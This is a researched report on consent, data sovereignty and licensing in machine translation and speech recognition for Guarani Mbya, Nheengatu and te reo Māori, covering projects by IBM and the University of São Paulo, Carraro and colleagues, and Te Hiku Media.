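Hutchinson (2024) explains in *Modeling the Sacred* that researchers keep returning to the Bible because it exists in more than 2,000 languages, is translated with great care, and is easy to obtain in electronic form. He found thousands of papers on language technology that seem to use religious texts. He classified 88 of those that mention the Bible, and 48 per cent concerned Indigenous languages. Few of the papers discuss the text's religious nature. Meta has trained speech models for more than a thousand languages partly on recorded scripture readings.

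Hutchinson points out that some Indigenous communities have used Bible translations to maintain their languages. The Anindilyakwa people of northern Australia reinterpreted the missions' Christianity in their own way. Speakers who read little else in their language may know the New Testament better than any other text. An outside researcher who removes it from the training data on their behalf is also making a decision about their culture without them.

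Hutchinson, however, stresses that the translators' purpose was often to win converts, and that the imbalance of power between global religions and small cultures persists. He considers a thought experiment in which researchers judge the practice as if they did not know whether their own religion was the endangered one, but he doubts that anyone can set their background aside. He would prefer that they state their own religious position and talk to members of the communities concerned. He also describes how Masakhane, a grassroots African project, had been training machine translators on a collection of texts from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. After lawyers advised it in 2023 that this breached copyright, Masakhane asked the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission, and they declined. They could refuse because they owned the texts, but speakers of the 300 languages in the collection had no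 comparable right.

The technical argument for using scripture is fairly weak in the Guarani Mbya case. Domingues and colleagues warn that removing toxic data may leave too little to build anything, but their dictionary-only model worked to some extent, and adding the Bible improved a poor translator only slightly. Where a people has no dictionary and the New Testament is the only source, removing it would leave no data, but the Bible-only models produced little except scripture. Domingues and colleagues leave the choice open for communities that need a translator quickly. Pinhanez and colleagues draw a firmer conclusion from the same experiment and advise developers not to use problematic sources at all, because contamination is likely.

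Members of the group followed that advice in *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (Gonçalves, Cavalin and Pinhanez, 2025), leaving the Bible and all other religious texts out of their training data. They fine-tuned a different base model, Meta's NLLB-200, which already covers 200 languages, including the related Guarani of Paraguay. After fine-tuning on 3,319 everyday pairs, their Guarani Mbya-to-Portuguese translator scored 40.2 on chrF, up from 15.8. The best 2024 model trained with scripture had scored 32, but the comparison is loose because the 2025 test had only 121 sentences, a different target language and cleaner data. Still, the results suggest that a better base model can improve translation more than adding 6,340 Bible verses to the training data.

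They also built a translator from Portuguese into Guarani Mbya, which scored 43.4. Its errors may reach children who are still learning to write Guarani Mbya, whereas errors in English or Portuguese translations mislead outsiders.

According to their ethics statement, every author whose work went into the dataset knew of the study and consented. The statement does not mention permission from Guarani Mbya speakers, which by the group's own rule should come before anyone shares the data. Leaving scripture out of the fine-tuning data also does not guarantee that the model was never trained on it, since Meta chose what went into NLLB-200. Gonçalves and colleagues evaluated their translators only with automatic scores, and an automatic score had rated "he killed three of the jesus" well above average.

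## One project suspended, another approved: Guarani Mbya and Nheengatu

In 2023, Guarani Mbya-speaking high-school students at Tenondé Porã, a community of about 1,500 people on Indigenous land at the edge of São Paulo, spent three months in class trying a translator built by IBM and the University of São Paulo. The community then asked the team to stop, and it did. The same researchers moved on to Nheengatu, an Amazonian language for which an Indigenous assembly, two villages and a federation agreed to a school project that began in 2025. In October 2026, a different team published a Nheengatu translator that anyone can download, without the agreement of any Nheengatu body.

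### Fourteen workshops with a poor translator

Pinhanez and colleagues began by meeting the leaders of Tenondé Porã three times. Anyone present could speak, and the discussion continued at its own pace until people agreed. The community then invited the team to try out writing tools with its high-school students, who spoke Guarani Mbya fluently but were still learning to write it.

The team ran the 14 weekly workshops much as the leaders had run the meetings. Students could step out to smoke their pipes, and small children came in to watch. In the second workshop the researchers showed a translator from Guarani Mbya to Portuguese that they knew was bad, to make clear that they didn't know the language and were people who could fail, "sometimes miserably".

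The students found almost no use for the translator, but it got them talking about what would help them write. The team then added a dictionary and a tool that suggested the next word. Students mostly ignored the suggestions too, though within a few sessions they were writing longer sentences. One of the best workshops used pictures of a recent Guarani protest for land rights in São Paulo, which had ended in a confrontation with riot police.

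Students also told the researchers that they sometimes wrote in their own language in the public chat of Free Fire, an online game, so that other players couldn't understand them. A public translator into Portuguese would end that privacy, and a better translator would end it sooner, a harm that accuracy scores don't measure. Neither of the team's accounts links this habit to the community's later decision.

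### The request to stop

About four months into the project, the community told the team that it was worried about exposing its language and culture to the internet. Fast internet had reached the area only a year before, and people were still debating which websites and apps to allow. The community asked the team to suspend work while the community discussed how the project should continue, and the team did so.

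The only explanations on record come from the researchers. In *Processos e Produtos do Projeto “Processamento Ético de Línguas Indígenas”*, the project's linguists, Finbow, Storto and colleagues (2026), write that the leaders were uncomfortable with machine translation of their language. The linguists understood this unease to come partly from the general nervousness about AI that followed the launch of ChatGPT, and partly from a fear that somebody might hack the technology and use it against the community, for instance to get at religious and political matters that it wanted to protect.

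The journal printed its reviewers' comments with the article. One reviewer, Bruna Franchetto, the linguist who has written about "orthographies of domination", asked whether only the leaders had objected and what had made them uncomfortable. She considered "leaders" a vague word. The published article gives the researchers' understanding of the reasons but does not identify who objected. The other reviewer, Evandro Bonfim, wanted more on how each people conceives of its language, because secrecy is part of that conception for many Indigenous peoples.

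A developer's next step depends on what the leaders meant by these comments. If they mainly feared hackers, better security and a clearer explanation might persuade them. If they thought outsiders should not be able to read Guarani Mbya at will, a more secure translator would not address their objection, because it would still let outsiders read the language. The fear of exposure had some basis in either case. A model trained on a dictionary and folk tales contains no community secrets, but it would help a stranger make sense of messages that the community had written for itself.

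### What the suspension stopped, and what it left running

The team could stop because it had not given out any copies of the translator. Students had used it through a web page, on laptops that the researchers brought.

The researchers also assured the community that they had collected no language data, which meant there were no recordings to return and no model to retrain without them. According to the linguists' account, however, students in one workshop loaded videos they had recorded into ELAN, a program for transcribing speech, as an exercise. This is consistent with Finbow and colleagues' statement that the project collected no data if the files stayed with the students. A community in this position would still want to ask whether any files remained on the laptops.

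Laboratory research on Guarani Mbya continued after the suspension. Pinhanez and colleagues say that they suspended further work on the writing assistant, and Finbow and colleagues say that the project discarded the translator, but the dictionary and stories remained on the researchers' computers. The study of Bible phrases appeared in 2024. In December 2025 Gonçalves and colleagues, two of whom had led the earlier work, reported new Guarani Mbya translators in both directions. Under the team's containment rules, experiments that stay in the laboratory need no permission. The people of Tenondé Porã could therefore stop a tool in their school, but not research on their language. Someone who heard that the translator had been discarded would probably not guess that the researchers had since built new ones.

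Neither account reports that the community finished deliberating. By 2026 the linguists were describing the work as discontinued. In effect, the team treated the lack of an answer as a no, which is how prior consent is supposed to work.

The linguists kept working in the region after the Guarani Mbya said no to a translator. People from Itaóca Tupi and Barigui, two villages on the São Paulo coast, had attended the first meeting with the Guarani Mbya, and they asked for help with their own language, Guarani Nhandewa. The two villages have three speakers left, all over 60. The project there uses no AI. A linguist and a native speaker from a nearby village give a class every two weeks, and the team makes games and teaching materials with the teachers.

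### Use first, collect later

The experience at Tenondé Porã led Pinhanez and colleagues to propose a different order of work. AI developers usually gather text, mostly from the internet, train a model on it, release the model, and then train it again on data collected from its users. The people who wrote the original text have no part in this process, and users take part only after the release.

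That order also works badly for a small language for technical reasons. The team had trained a program to recognise seven Brazilian Indigenous languages, which a developer would need to find text in those languages online. Its accuracy on text from outside the Bible ranged from 37 to 92 per cent, and it did much worse when the test included large amounts of text in widely used languages. The researchers found the alternative, asking speakers for recordings and promising them a tool later, very difficult, partly because many communities have good reason to distrust people who come to collect things.

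Their proposed cycle begins with a starter model. With the community's approval, developers build it from dictionaries, grammars, theses and schoolbooks that already exist. It may be poor. The community uses it anyway, and that use drives two loops:

- In the short-term loop, developers collect data and retrain the model, but the community takes part in the key decisions and supervises closely. The data are private, belong to the community and serve only purposes it has authorised.
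- In the long-term loop, the community sets up its own rules for governing the data, its members learn to run the system, and it takes over the model.

The code could be open to everyone, since it works for any language. The training data and the finished model would stay under the community's control.

This order lets people learn what a translator does to their language before anyone asks them for recordings, and at first they risk only some classroom time. A council that has watched the tool mistranslate a story can give better-informed consent than one that has only sat through a presentation.

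The team's approach has two weaknesses. First, the starter model draws on texts that speakers gave to linguists decades ago for other reasons, and approval at that stage is easy to skip. The team had a working Nheengatu prototype by the month it first asked a Nheengatu-speaking assembly for approval. Second, the handover that would give a community lasting power is still a plan, and none of the team's accounts describes a community running its own model.

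### A better translator for a different language

Nheengatu descends from Tupinambá, the coastal language Europeans encountered in Brazil in the sixteenth century. Jesuit missions carried it up the Amazon, where people of many ethnic groups used it as their common language until Portugal imposed Portuguese in 1757. Estimates of its speakers today range from 6,000 to 20,000. Some peoples adopted it after losing their own languages, including the Baré of the upper Rio Negro, who now consider it part of their identity. The municipality of São Gabriel da Cachoeira made it an official language in 2002, alongside Portuguese and two others, though Finbow and colleagues say this status is rarely put into practice.

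Accounts differ on who chose Nheengatu. Finbow and colleagues write that the project began the translator at the request of two Baré communities. Pinhanez and colleagues write that the team chose the language because it had plenty of published material, the university had experts in it, and Indigenous people were already leading translation work. The second account fits the dates better, because the team had reported results for a finished translator by July 2024 and first visited the two communities that September. The communities' request was probably for the school project.

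The first Nheengatu translator, trained on about 6,800 sentence pairs, was not much better than the Guarani Mbya one. Raters judged 42 per cent of its English outputs very wrong. While rating them, the researchers noticed many errors in their data, such as blank translations and stray dictionary notation. Most were left over from using scripts to convert books into sentence pairs. The researchers checked every pair by hand, removed about 6 per cent and corrected basic errors in about 10 per cent.

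The average BLEU score, the word-matching measure, rose from 18.9 to 38.6. Raters now judged 48 per cent of the outputs near perfect, and the share they considered unusable fell from 58 to 27 per cent. The researchers concluded that a model with so little training data also learns the mistakes in that data. The old translator produced blanks and dictionary notation because its training examples contained them.

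The translator improved, but by somewhat less than the figures suggest. The team cleaned the test sentences too, so the new translator was no longer tested on sentences whose reference translation was blank. The test sentences were also a random sample from the same sources as the training data. Sentences from those sources are short, averaging fewer than five words in the group's 2025 version of the dataset, so they are easier to translate than a school essay.

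Gonçalves and colleagues later compared the two languages and found that a translator into Portuguese they trained on only 500 Nheengatu pairs scored about as well as one trained on 3,319 Guarani Mbya pairs. They suspect that Guarani Mbya's more complex word forms and freer word order make it harder to translate with this method. If they are right, the students at Tenondé Porã may have given up less than it seems, because a useful translator could still have been far off.

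### Four agreements on the Rio Negro

The Nheengatu school project, Yẽgatu Digital, worked through existing institutions on the Rio Negro. The team followed the protocols of the Federation of Indigenous Organizations of the Rio Negro (FOIRN), which has represented the region's peoples for more than thirty years.

| Date | Who agreed | What they agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | The assembly of CAIBARNX, a local Indigenous organisation | To explore a partnership, and to let the researchers and technicians onto Indigenous land |
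| September 2024 | Leaders and teachers in Juruti, a village of about 20 families | Weekly school workshops, if the team supplied the equipment |
| September 2024 | Teachers in Tabocal dos Pereira, a village of about 100 families | Weekly school workshops, if the tools used the local spelling |
| May 2025 | FOIRN and the University of São Paulo, with IBM taking part | Two digital classrooms, research, and joint development of language tools |

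The villages lie about five hours by small boat from São Gabriel da Cachoeira, and both had volunteered. In Juruti the team met about 15 people over three meetings and showed them a video of the writing assistant. Most agreed that the school could test it. Their main worry was the internet itself, which had arrived by satellite and was taking up their children's time. In Tabocal dos Pereira the teachers switched it off at ten each night. Students there told the team they spoke Nheengatu with each other every day but never used it online. Older people remembered the mission schools, which until the 1970s often punished children for speaking an Indigenous language.

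The assembly's approval had more force than a typical ethics form because it covered entry to the land, and the workshops could not have happened without it. But it gave the assembly no control over a translator that researchers in São Paulo had already built from published books.

It is hard to tell how much the May 2025 agreement adds. Yẽgatu Digital describes commitments to education, research and tool development, based on "listening, co-responsibility and indigenous autonomy", but mentions no rule on who may publish the models or what happens to them if the partnership ends. Finbow and colleagues make a firmer commitment, writing that the tools are the property of the speaker communities, which will decide on access and use. That is close to a veto, but a federation would want it in a contract, partly because the people involved can change jobs. Pinhanez, who leads the project, left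 IBM in 2025.

### In the classroom

Two teachers from the villages had started work on the app in April 2025, a month before the signing. *Designing a writing assistant for the Nheengatu Language* (Pinhanez, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the teachers corrected dictionary entries, wrote texts in the app and picked out words unsuitable for a school, which the team then used to build filters. They made these decisions about content before any student used the app.

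In July the team installed a classroom in each village, with 20 tablets, a satellite connection and solar panels. A private donor paid for the classrooms, which cost about US$8,500 each. Workshops for about 75 students began in August over video link. The students' first job was to name the app. They proposed 23 names and opened the vote to the rest of the community. *Pinimasa Yẽgatu Rupi*, "Writing in Yẽgatu", won with 37 of 96 votes.

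Pinhanez, Cordeiro and colleagues report several problems. The facilitator in São Paulo doesn't speak Nheengatu and couldn't always hear the room. Shy students didn't admit their difficulties through a screen. Many expected the assistant to teach them, and the team had to explain that it would help them write but would not replace their teachers.

The partners planned a joint evaluation for the end of 2025, and by then FOIRN had expressed interest in extending the classrooms to ten more Baré schools. The fullest account from 2026 is a June article by Finbow and colleagues. They count the Nheengatu partnership as a success and report strong support from the two villages after two years of talks. They give no results from the joint evaluation and no figures on whether students now write more Nheengatu online, which was the project's purpose. There is decent evidence that the communities wanted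 the project, but little evidence yet on whether the tool works.

### Choosing a spelling is part of the release

The teachers' condition about spelling was a bigger demand than it may look, because Nheengatu has no settled orthography. Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (*The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, 2026), who built the openly published translator, found at least four spelling traditions in their written sources: an academic one, a missionary one from the New Testament, one used by schools on the Rio Negro, and one devised for smartphone menus. Even the name "Nheengatu" becomes "Yẽgatu" in the Rio Negro spelling.

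Carraro and colleagues measured how much accent marks vary in their training data. Words that appear with different accent marks in different places make up 70 per cent of the running text in Nheengatu and 32 per cent in the matching Portuguese. Much of the Portuguese figure probably comes from separate words that differ only by an accent, such as *e* ("and") and *é* ("is"). In the official Nheengatu translation of Brazil's Constitution, a single edited book, the word for "states" appears as *istadu-ita* 63 times and *istadu-itá* 23 times.

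A tool that translates from Nheengatu can learn to read every spelling, but one that translates into Nheengatu has to choose a spelling, and any choice will look wrong to some readers. The choice matters more in a school, because children who are learning to write will copy what the app shows them. A tool that used the academic spelling would have contradicted the Baré teachers' lessons. The federation's partners could prevent this because they were involved before the tool existed. The team made what it calls important modifications, and the app now offers a choice of orthographies.

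Many of the students' phones lack the tilde and other marks that the local spelling needs, so even a student who knows the right spelling may be unable to type it. Pinhanez, Cordeiro and colleagues list a Nheengatu keyboard among the next things to build, and it may help with writing more than the translator does.

### A Nheengatu translator that anyone can download

Carraro and colleagues, who work at universities in Spain, Brazil and the United States and at a Brazilian federal court, had no part in the FOIRN project. They assembled about 14,500 pairs of Portuguese and Nheengatu sentences, roughly twice as many as the IBM group had, and fine-tuned two sizes of NLLB-200, the Meta translation model that Gonçalves and colleagues had also used.

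The researchers built their data around the Nheengatu translation of Brazil's Constitution, which fifteen Indigenous translators worked on for two years and Brazil's Supreme Court and National Justice Council published in 2023. They matched it to the Portuguese by article, paragraph and item number, which gave 2,482 usable pairs. The rest of the data came from dictionaries, schoolbooks, a grammatical corpus and transcribed conversations. Only 23 training pairs (0.2 per cent) are religious, so this translator was trained on little of the scripture that caused problems for the Guarani Mbya one.

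Its quality depends heavily on the kind of text. The score here is chrF++, a version of the character-matching score that also counts matching words.

| Text translated into Nheengatu | chrF++ |
|---|---|
| Short sentences, mostly from dictionaries | 64 to 65 |
| Transcribed conversation | 45 to 47 |
| Articles of the Constitution that the model had not seen | 32 to 33 |

Conversation scored about 23 before the researchers added 3,408 new pairs, a third of them transcribed speech. The score then rose, which is the paper's best technical result. Results on legal text stayed poor whatever they tried. In the unseen articles, the larger model used the expected Nheengatu term only about half the time, partly because the terms vary between written sources.

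The paper gives sensible reasons for publishing. Nheengatu is an official language, but Google Translate does not offer it, and even a recent release covering 1,600 languages leaves it out. The IBM group's data, models and test sentences are private, so outsiders cannot check its scores or build on its work. Brazilian law places official texts such as the Constitution outside copyright, and its Indigenous translators produced the translation for the public to read.

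Their safeguards go further than most. They publish the dictionary examples with the written permission of the dictionary's author, and where permission is still pending, they share the extraction code instead of the text. They describe the translator as a reading and writing aid, never a source of official translations. They call the glossary and spellings provisional and say that future governance should involve speakers from several regions and spelling traditions. They have also designed a test in which paid speakers judge 75 items, including some unlabeled human translations. The test was under way when the paper appeared, and its results are not included.

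The researchers also wrote to the Academia da Língua Nheengatu, a language academy founded in 2021, and got no reply. They stated that "silence is not treated as consent", but then published four models.

### Did the open team need to publish when it did?

Those two steps are hard to reconcile. If silence is not consent, the team had no consent. The team concludes only that its spellings and glossary have no authority without the academy's endorsement. That is true, but it concerns how people should regard the models and doesn't address whether the models should be online. On spelling, the team writes that "which norm to produce is therefore a community decision". But the downloadable models already produce one spelling or another, sometimes following the style of the input, and the switch that would let a community choose is still a proposal.

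The academy may have been the wrong institution to contact. It is the only Nheengatu institution named in the ethics statement, and the authors say they treat no institution as uniquely authoritative. By then, FOIRN had been in a formal partnership on Nheengatu tools for more than a year. An email to the federation would not have settled the matter for every speaker, but it would probably have reached someone used to answering this kind of question.

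Eleven speakers' conversations went into the training and test data under a licence that permits non-commercial reuse with credit. The ethics statement covers this licence but does not mention whether anyone asked the speakers about building a translator. Three of the finished models are licensed for non-commercial use only. The fourth, built on a different base model but trained on the same corpus, carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. This seems inconsistent with the non-commercial purpose the authors describe.

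The best defence of the release is that withholding the weights would have protected little. The sources are mostly public, and training the smaller model takes under 80 minutes on a single high-end graphics processor, so any competent team could soon do the same. This is a good argument against relying on secrecy but a weaker one for publishing the weights. Few of the people who might put out careless Nheengatu text would build a translator themselves, but many more would download one.

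Open publication also reaches people the federation's agreement leaves out. FOIRN represents the Rio Negro, but communities on the lower Tapajós, elsewhere in the Amazon and in the Northeast are also reviving Nheengatu. They are not party to the agreement and have no access to the app, so the downloadable model is the only one available to teachers there. FOIRN also could not have licensed an open release on behalf of all speakers, because Nheengatu belongs to several peoples and no single body can consent for them all.

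The IBM and São Paulo group has not always waited for a community either. Its wider project includes translators for Old Tupi, the ancestor of Nheengatu. Old Tupi has no native speakers, but three peoples, the Potiguara, Tupinambá and Tupiniquim, are reviving it. One of the translators already runs on a public website. Finbow and colleagues explain that the sources are in the public domain, and that the researchers are getting the tools to work first and will adapt them to the communities' needs later if necessary. The group had argued against roughly this order of work for living languages.

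For Nheengatu, there was another option besides these two routes. Carraro and colleagues could have published their code, their test sentences and the data they had permission to share, and withheld the weights until speakers had rated the output and a Nheengatu institution had answered. Other researchers could then have checked nearly everything in the paper. Waiting would have delayed the release of the weights by a few months, compared with the two years of talks on the Rio Negro. The IBM and São Paulo team can still switch off the two villages' writing assistant, but if the academy answers the letter it was sent and says no, it will be too late to withhold the Nheengatu weights.

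## Te reo Māori: a radio station writes its own licence

Te Hiku Media, a radio station in the small town of Kaitaia in the Far North of New Zealand, has made a speech recogniser, a synthetic voice and a pronunciation app for te reo Māori, the Māori language. Outside researchers built the Brazilian translators, but Te Hiku belongs to the speakers' own tribes. It keeps the recordings behind its tools private, and anyone who uses the tools has to accept a licence it wrote, based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. The licence gives Te Hiku considerable control over people who ask for access. OpenAI did not ask, and trained its speech recogniser, Whisper, on te reo audio from the web.

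Te Hiku dates from 1990 and belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes: Ngāti Kurī, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. Te Hiku Media's own history, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), traces the station's move into technology to a meeting of elders and other native speakers on 30 May 2013. They passed two resolutions, which Harley's *Teaching the machines to speak* (2025) summarises as nurturing the Māori spoken in the region and using new technology to make sure it survives. Peter-Lucas Jones, the chief executive, also chairs the tribal assembly of Te Aupōuri. Te Hiku had a mandate from the start, at least for the Far North, whereas the researchers in São Paulo needed two years of talks to get one on the Rio Negro.

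### Three hundred hours in ten days

By 2017 Te Hiku had digitised thousands of hours of old broadcasts, and its staff found it slow to transcribe them by hand. A speech recogniser would be faster, but training one requires transcribed audio, and Te Hiku had little.

The solution was to have volunteers read sentences aloud from a screen, so that each recording came with its transcript. According to the New Zealand news site The Spinoff, Te Hiku launched a competition in 2018 to record people speaking te reo and collected more than 300 hours of read speech in ten days. The early versions of Te Hiku's speech recogniser had only about 400 hours of training data in total.

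Te Hiku attributes its success in gathering recordings partly to the trust it had built as a tribal broadcaster. Jones said in Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* (April 2023) that Te Hiku had turned down offers from several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. He said it was for Māori to decide whether Apple's voice assistant, Siri, ever speaks te reo.

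### What the accuracy figures measure

RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024), a press release from New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, quotes Jones as saying that Te Hiku's recogniser is 92 per cent accurate on te reo and 82 per cent accurate on speech that mixes te reo and English.

These percentages presumably come from the word error rate, the usual measure for speech recognisers. The tester counts the words the program got wrong, left out or added, and divides by the number of words in a human transcript. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* that Te Hiku's rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent as the team moved to a newer model design and increased the training data from about 400 to 5,000 hours. An accuracy of 92 per cent would mean about eight errors per hundred words, so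 a ten-minute interview would still need about a hundred corrections.

The test sentences are Te Hiku's own, and its staff transcribed them using the project's spelling conventions. That works for comparing versions of its own model, but it makes comparison with other companies' figures unreliable. ElevenLabs, which sells voice software, uses FLEURS, a public set of recordings of sentences read aloud in about a hundred languages. On the Māori recordings, it reports error rates of 15.6 per cent for its own Scribe v1 and 36.5 per cent for Whisper Large v3. Te Hiku's model is probably the most accurate of the three, but only a test of all three on the same recordings would show by how much.

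Sentences read aloud are also easier to recognise than most real speech. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) tested Whisper on interviews that mix English with Cantonese, Taishanese and te reo, and found that some configurations did badly at detecting and transcribing the parts that were not in English. The University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) describes Te Hiku's plan to test its recogniser on harder material, including archive recordings of regional dialects, chants and songs, and to compare the results with human transcripts.

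### A better score that was not good enough to release

One of Te Hiku's decisions shows how it treats accuracy when the measured score differs from speakers' judgements. Its speech recogniser tended to drop text when a second person began to speak. The language specialists built a 60-minute test from radio news segments, each with a presenter and two interview clips. The engineers trained a new model on examples of changing speakers, and the word error rate fell.

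The specialists then read the transcripts. In much of the Far North, native speakers pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo*, "to listen", sounds like "hakarongo" but is still spelled with "wh". Earlier models had spelled such words correctly. The new one sometimes spelled them as they were pronounced, and turned *whakamua*, "forward", into *haka mua*, which means nothing. This usually counts as two errors, one wrong word and one added word. A few dozen such errors can go unnoticed in the average error rate if the model has improved elsewhere.

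Te Hiku held the model back. Leoni and colleagues explain that a lower error rate did not outweigh how the model represented the language community, and that Te Hiku answers to the five tribes. The model also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can begin a sentence. Either word could be grammatical in those sentences, and the team would have released the model with that fault.

The team suspected that 930 hours of added English had taught the model to link the "h" sound too firmly with the letter h. During the delay, it added about 90 hours of recordings with regional variation, from the same collecting project as the 2018 competition, and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switches between languages. The dialect forms came back, and the overall score improved further.

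Two or three language specialists and three or four engineers review each candidate model together, and the model is not released if the specialists think it isn't ready. The specialists are employees of the organisation, so the tribes exercise this veto indirectly. It works at the stage where the Brazilian projects had the most trouble, because the people who judge the output speak the language.

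### The licence, clause by clause

Te Hiku has written several versions of the Kaitiakitanga licence, all based on the idea of a *kaitiaki*, a guardian or caretaker. Te Hiku undertakes to manage the recordings people have entrusted to it, and any tool made from them, under *tikanga* (Māori customs and protocols), without claiming to own the recordings. Uses must respect the people the recordings came from, and any benefit must go back to them.

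| Version | What it covers | Who is guardian of what a user puts in | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Te Hiku's archive and collected recordings | Does not apply | No open release; Te Hiku decides each request under tikanga |
| Papa Reo API | The service that other software connects to | Whoever submitted the data | A signed agreement and a list of barred uses |
| Kaituhi | The transcription website | Whoever uploaded the data | No building of Māori datasets or language models with it |
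| Rongo | The pronunciation app | Te Hiku, if the user chooses to share a recording | Te Hiku may use shared recordings to improve its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation |

Papa Reo is Te Hiku Media's government-funded language technology programme, and its API is a hosted service that turns speech into text for other people's software. Under the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, the station remains guardian of the service and may grant access to people whose intentions it judges to fit Māori customs and values. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) adds that the team is too small to answer every request and gives priority to Indigenous communities and those who support them.

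Kukutai lists the prohibited uses as surveillance, tracking, building Māori corpora (large collections of text or speech), mining Māori data, and anything else inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty principles. The bans on surveillance and tracking matter because a recogniser can turn recorded phone calls into searchable text, which weakens the privacy speakers get from using a language few outsiders understand, as the Guarani Mbya students did in their game chat. The bans on building corpora and mining data protect Te Hiku's position. Without them, a company with thousands of hours of unlabelled Māori audio could run it all through Te Hiku's service, keep the transcripts and train a rival recogniser on them.

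Before connecting to the tools, applicants sign a legally binding agreement not to use them for any of the barred purposes. A developer who breaks the agreement is in breach of contract, and Te Hiku can also cut off the service. The named uses are fairly concrete, but the catch-all about data sovereignty principles would be harder to argue in court because the parties could disagree about what those principles require.

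**Users keep their own data.** A tribal archive that sends its recordings through the Papa Reo API remains their guardian, and may choose to let Te Hiku use them to improve its tools. Most commercial terms instead give the provider rights over what users upload. According to Te Hiku's history, Google's terms let the company create derivative works from uploads, which may include training AI on them.

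Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* follows the same rule and repeats, in stronger words, the ban on building Māori datasets and models. The Rongo app processes speech on the user's phone and sends nothing unless the user decides to share. If a user shares a recording, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of both the recording and the scores the model gave it. This design is good for privacy, but it puts a working copy of the pronunciation software on every user's phone. Te Hiku can replace that copy with an update, but it relies on the licence and the technical difficulty of extracting the software to stop someone from doing so.

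Te Hiku calls the licence a work in progress and reserves copyright in its wording, so others need permission to use it. A New Zealand government lab has that permission. According to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*, the licence is the default for Māori cultural content, and the lab embeds the wording in images, reports and videos so that the conditions stay attached.

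### Why Te Hiku does not use an open licence

An ordinary open-source licence lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the work, usually for any purpose. Te Hiku objects that not everyone can make use of that freedom. According to the licence's preamble, most Māori and other Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open technology because colonisation held back their ability to grow and innovate. A large company has the engineers and computers to turn 5,000 hours of free recordings into a product quickly, and could then sell it back to the people who made the recordings.

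A non-commercial licence, like the one Carraro and colleagues put on most of their Nheengatu models, would rule out the sale but not the non-commercial uses that worry Te Hiku, such as police monitoring of calls.

There are reasonable arguments against Te Hiku's restrictions. Te Hiku depends on openness, having built its first recogniser on software that Mozilla published and its current one on Nvidia's published tools. Its restrictions also affect other Māori. A South Island school that wants to adapt the recogniser to its own dialect cannot download it and has to wait for a small team in Kaitaia to answer. Te Hiku's history acknowledges the danger that Indigenous people who lock knowledge away to protect it may also keep it from their own descendants.

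The first point isn't very damaging, since Mozilla and Nvidia could afford to give their software away and chose to. The second is a real drawback. Te Hiku reduces it by giving Indigenous requests priority and by running public tools that anyone can use without having a copy of the model. Whether that is enough depends on how many Māori groups Te Hiku turns away or never answers, and it has not published those numbers.

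### Borrowing the national archive

In 2023 Te Hiku was the one asking for recordings. RNZ has more than 60 content-sharing partnerships, but had never let anyone use its archive to develop AI. That December it signed an agreement with Te Hiku that approved access in principle. Ngā Taonga Sound & Vision, the national audiovisual archive that looks after RNZ's historical recordings, then consulted Māori through an online meeting and direct conversations with individuals and iwi. The three organisations settled on four terms:

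- Nobody makes money from the access to the recordings.
- Te Hiku receives only material that RNZ has already broadcast and that carries no restrictions.
- Te Hiku may not rebroadcast or reuse the recordings except as agreed.
- The partners review the tools for better handling of dialect and more accurate transcription, especially of names no longer in use.

The first batch was a selection from a collection already open to the public, and RNZ planned to build Te Hiku's service into its own work. RNZ's head of technology, Mark Bullen, said that Te Hiku's values and position on data sovereignty fitted RNZ's responsibility for the voices in its archive. The licence therefore helped Te Hiku get data as well as withhold it, because an institution that would hesitate to give its archive to a technology company could give it to a guardian.

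The terms cover the recordings in more detail than the model. If a family objects to its grandfather's voice being in the training data, Te Hiku can delete the file, but the published terms don't cover what the recogniser has already learned from it. They also don't make clear whether the ban on making money applies only to fees for the recordings or also stops Te Hiku from charging for a recogniser trained on them.

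Consulting iwi was probably the most anyone could do for speakers who may be long dead. It falls short of consent from each family, but the second term partly makes up for this by limiting the project to what the public has already heard.

### Taiuru's six licences

Te Hiku answers to five tribes, but te reo is the language of all Māori, and people from around the country sent in recordings. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, thinks that questions of authority like this one need to be answered under Māori law. In *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences* (2021), he argues that discussions of Māori data sovereignty have mostly ignored traditional Māori models of property and have relied on Eurocentric views of Māori society and on licences that contradict Māori sovereignty. He borrows the judge Joe Williams's contrast between the law of Kupe, the Māori explorer, and the common law that Captain Cook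 brought.

He objects mainly to the word "Māori". Before colonisation, people identified themselves by family (*whānau*), clan (*hapū*) and tribe (*iwi*), and authority over knowledge was divided the same way. Each iwi is autonomous and no single body represents all Māori, so "Māori data" has no obvious guardian. He also warns that New Zealand legislation lets anyone claim to be Māori without proof.

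Taiuru proposes six licences, one each for Māori in general, iwi, hapū, marae (the community's meeting ground), whānau and Māori organisations. Each names its group as guardian. He also revises a set of data sovereignty principles from the Māori network Te Mana Raraunga. In his version, non-Māori can borrow Māori data but not own it, groups may ask for the removal of data that goes against tikanga, and collective rights will sometimes override individual rights.

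Taiuru's six licences are all modified versions of Te Hiku's text and keep its preamble almost word for word, but they change who holds the data. When someone from an East Coast tribe shares a recording on Rongo, Te Hiku becomes its guardian. Under Taiuru's scheme, the recording could stay with that person's hapū.

This is closer to how authority over knowledge works in Māori society, but it would be hard to apply to a speech recogniser. A model trained on voices from dozens of hapū mixes them, so if each hapū had a veto, a single refusal could mean retraining the whole model. Te Hiku's arrangement follows Māori practice less closely but is much easier to run.

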